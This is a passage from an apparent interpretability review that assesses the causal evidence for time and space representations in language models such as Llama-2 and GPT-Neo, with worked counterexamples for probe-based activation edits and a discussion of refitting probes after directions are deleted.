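Gurnee and Tegmark held a single neuron, the layer-19 time neuron in Llama-2-7B, at chosen values and found that this could change the decade the model gave for a song, film or book. This result is better evidence against the whole entity being swapped than a result from copying a whole activation, because one number can't replace everything the model encodes about a song.

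The same result could come from a neuron that only makes the model more likely to write an "8" than a "7" after "19", without representing when anything happened. Researchers could test this by asking questions whose answers aren't dates, such as whether a song came out before the Moon landing. If the neuron encodes the song's date, setting it to a value for a later date should change that answer too, but not the model's answer about who sang the song. Researchers could also compare the neuron with others that affect digits.

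Gurnee and Tegmark's neuron ablations have a similar limitation. Their largest effects were on words associated with climate or Europe, which doesn't show whether the same neurons affect the longitude that Llama-2 gives for Novosibirsk. Fixing a neuron at zero or another arbitrary number can also put the model in a state that no text would produce, which is one reason Huang and colleagues copy values from real prompts.

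### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causal evidence missing from Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and cities from 100 countries. To distinguish cities with the same name, they added the administrative district, as in "London, Ontario".

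They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then changed the activations a little at a time to reduce the probe's error:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

A trained classifier predicted a city's country from the model's last layer. It became more accurate as edits to an earlier layer reduced L, the difference between the predicted and true locations. Edits in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect.

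Chen and colleagues then moved the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for South American countries rose and those for Asian countries fell, though not by enough to change its answer. They take this as evidence that the models learn a world model of space and don't simply memorise their training data.

A model with only country labels would produce the same pattern. The probe described earlier has a weight vector w that is the sum of the country directions, each multiplied by its country's longitude. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, adding −0.01w to an activation changes the feature for country c by −0.01 × longitude(c).

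| Country | Approximate longitude | Change in its feature |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 138 | −1.38 |
| China | 104 | −1.04 |
| Brazil | −52 | +0.52 |
| Argentina | −64 | +0.64 |

The Asian countries fall and the South American ones rise, even though the model in this example has no map. The arrangement comes from the coordinates used to train the probe. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's direction affects predictions about countries, but it can't show that the model arranges those countries in space.

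Chen and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. For GPT-Neo, the distances between countries' activations had an average rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.21 with the real distances. That suggests the activations are arranged geographically, but only weakly. Static word vectors also have some geographical arrangement.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo's own predictions, using prompts such as "London, Ontario is located in the country of". After 80 steps towards the true location, accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points. They suggest that better spatial information couldn't help much because GPT-Neo was already close to its best. After 80 steps away from the true location, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

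The sizes of the edits could also explain the difference. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the probe's error by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.95 for steps towards the truth and 1.05 for steps away from it, 80 steps shrink an error of 10 degrees to about 0.2 degrees or enlarge it to about 500 degrees, which is outside the range of latitude and longitude. An edit that large may simply damage the activation. Chen and colleagues report no random edit of the same size for this test, so it's hard to tell whether the direction mattered.

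The district names are another problem, because "Ontario" is enough to identify Canada without any information about where London, Ontario lies. For the probes, Chen and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in the prompt, including the district's. They also kept city names in their original spelling, so accents such as the one in "São Paulo" may have given further clues. For GPT-Neo's own predictions, they edited the last token of the name, which was probably part of the district, so the edit may have interfered with the association between "Ontario" and "Canada".

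All of these tests measured the country. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether Tokyo kept its language, its population or its landmarks when it moved towards Buenos Aires, so the results don't rule out a partial change of identity either.

### Deleting a fact and checking that it has gone

Instead of replacing a property, researchers can delete it and see whether the model gets worse. The simplest way is to remove the single direction a probe uses. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither outcome shows much unless the researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations, which may still contain the information.

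Suppose the activation stores the answer y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the model, like the old probe, reads only the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still available. If the model reads the second copy, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on y. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

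Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, new probes were 100% accurate before and after a direction was removed. Removing one direction changed the new probe's accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two of 60 runs, which covered different tasks, architectures and random seeds. But the models lost close to a third of their accuracy on the bracket task.

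In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used to delete properties such as part of speech, the researcher removes the probe's direction, trains another probe, removes that one's direction too, and continues until no linear probe predicts the property better than chance. The researcher then runs the model on the remaining representation.

Deleting many directions can harm a model whatever information they contain, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Two small pretrained models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when the full set was deleted, but less than 3% when random directions were deleted. In some of these cases, deleting only one direction had made the information look unimportant. On the bracket task, deleting more than 32 random directions also began to harm the models, so the comparison has to use the same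 number of directions.

Even with these controls, a linear probe at chance doesn't rule out information stored in a nonlinear form. Jiang also cites work by Makelov and colleagues on edits that change the output as if they had changed a feature, but act through a normally dormant pathway. This could also happen with DAS, because it searches for any directions that produce the required answers.

The refitting argument implies that zeroing one space neuron is a weak test of whether Llama-2 needs a city's location, since thousands of other coordinates could still encode it. Chen and colleagues' edits move the activation so that one probe outputs the wrong location. They don't delete the original location, which a new probe might still recover.

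Deleting location more thoroughly again makes it hard to tell whether an intervention has changed one fact or the whole entity. Removing every direction that helps predict the longitudes of familiar cities could also remove much of what distinguishes one city from another. A model that could no longer place Novosibirsk in Russia might also have lost the information about which city the prompt was about.

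Questions about unrelated facts would help to detect this, as would testing the deletion on cities that weren't used to choose the directions. Barenholtz's activations with country membership removed would be a good place to start, because they have already passed a version of the refitting check. If Llama-2, run on those activations, still gave the correct river or football club for a city but not the correct continent, the deletion would have removed something narrower than the city's identity.
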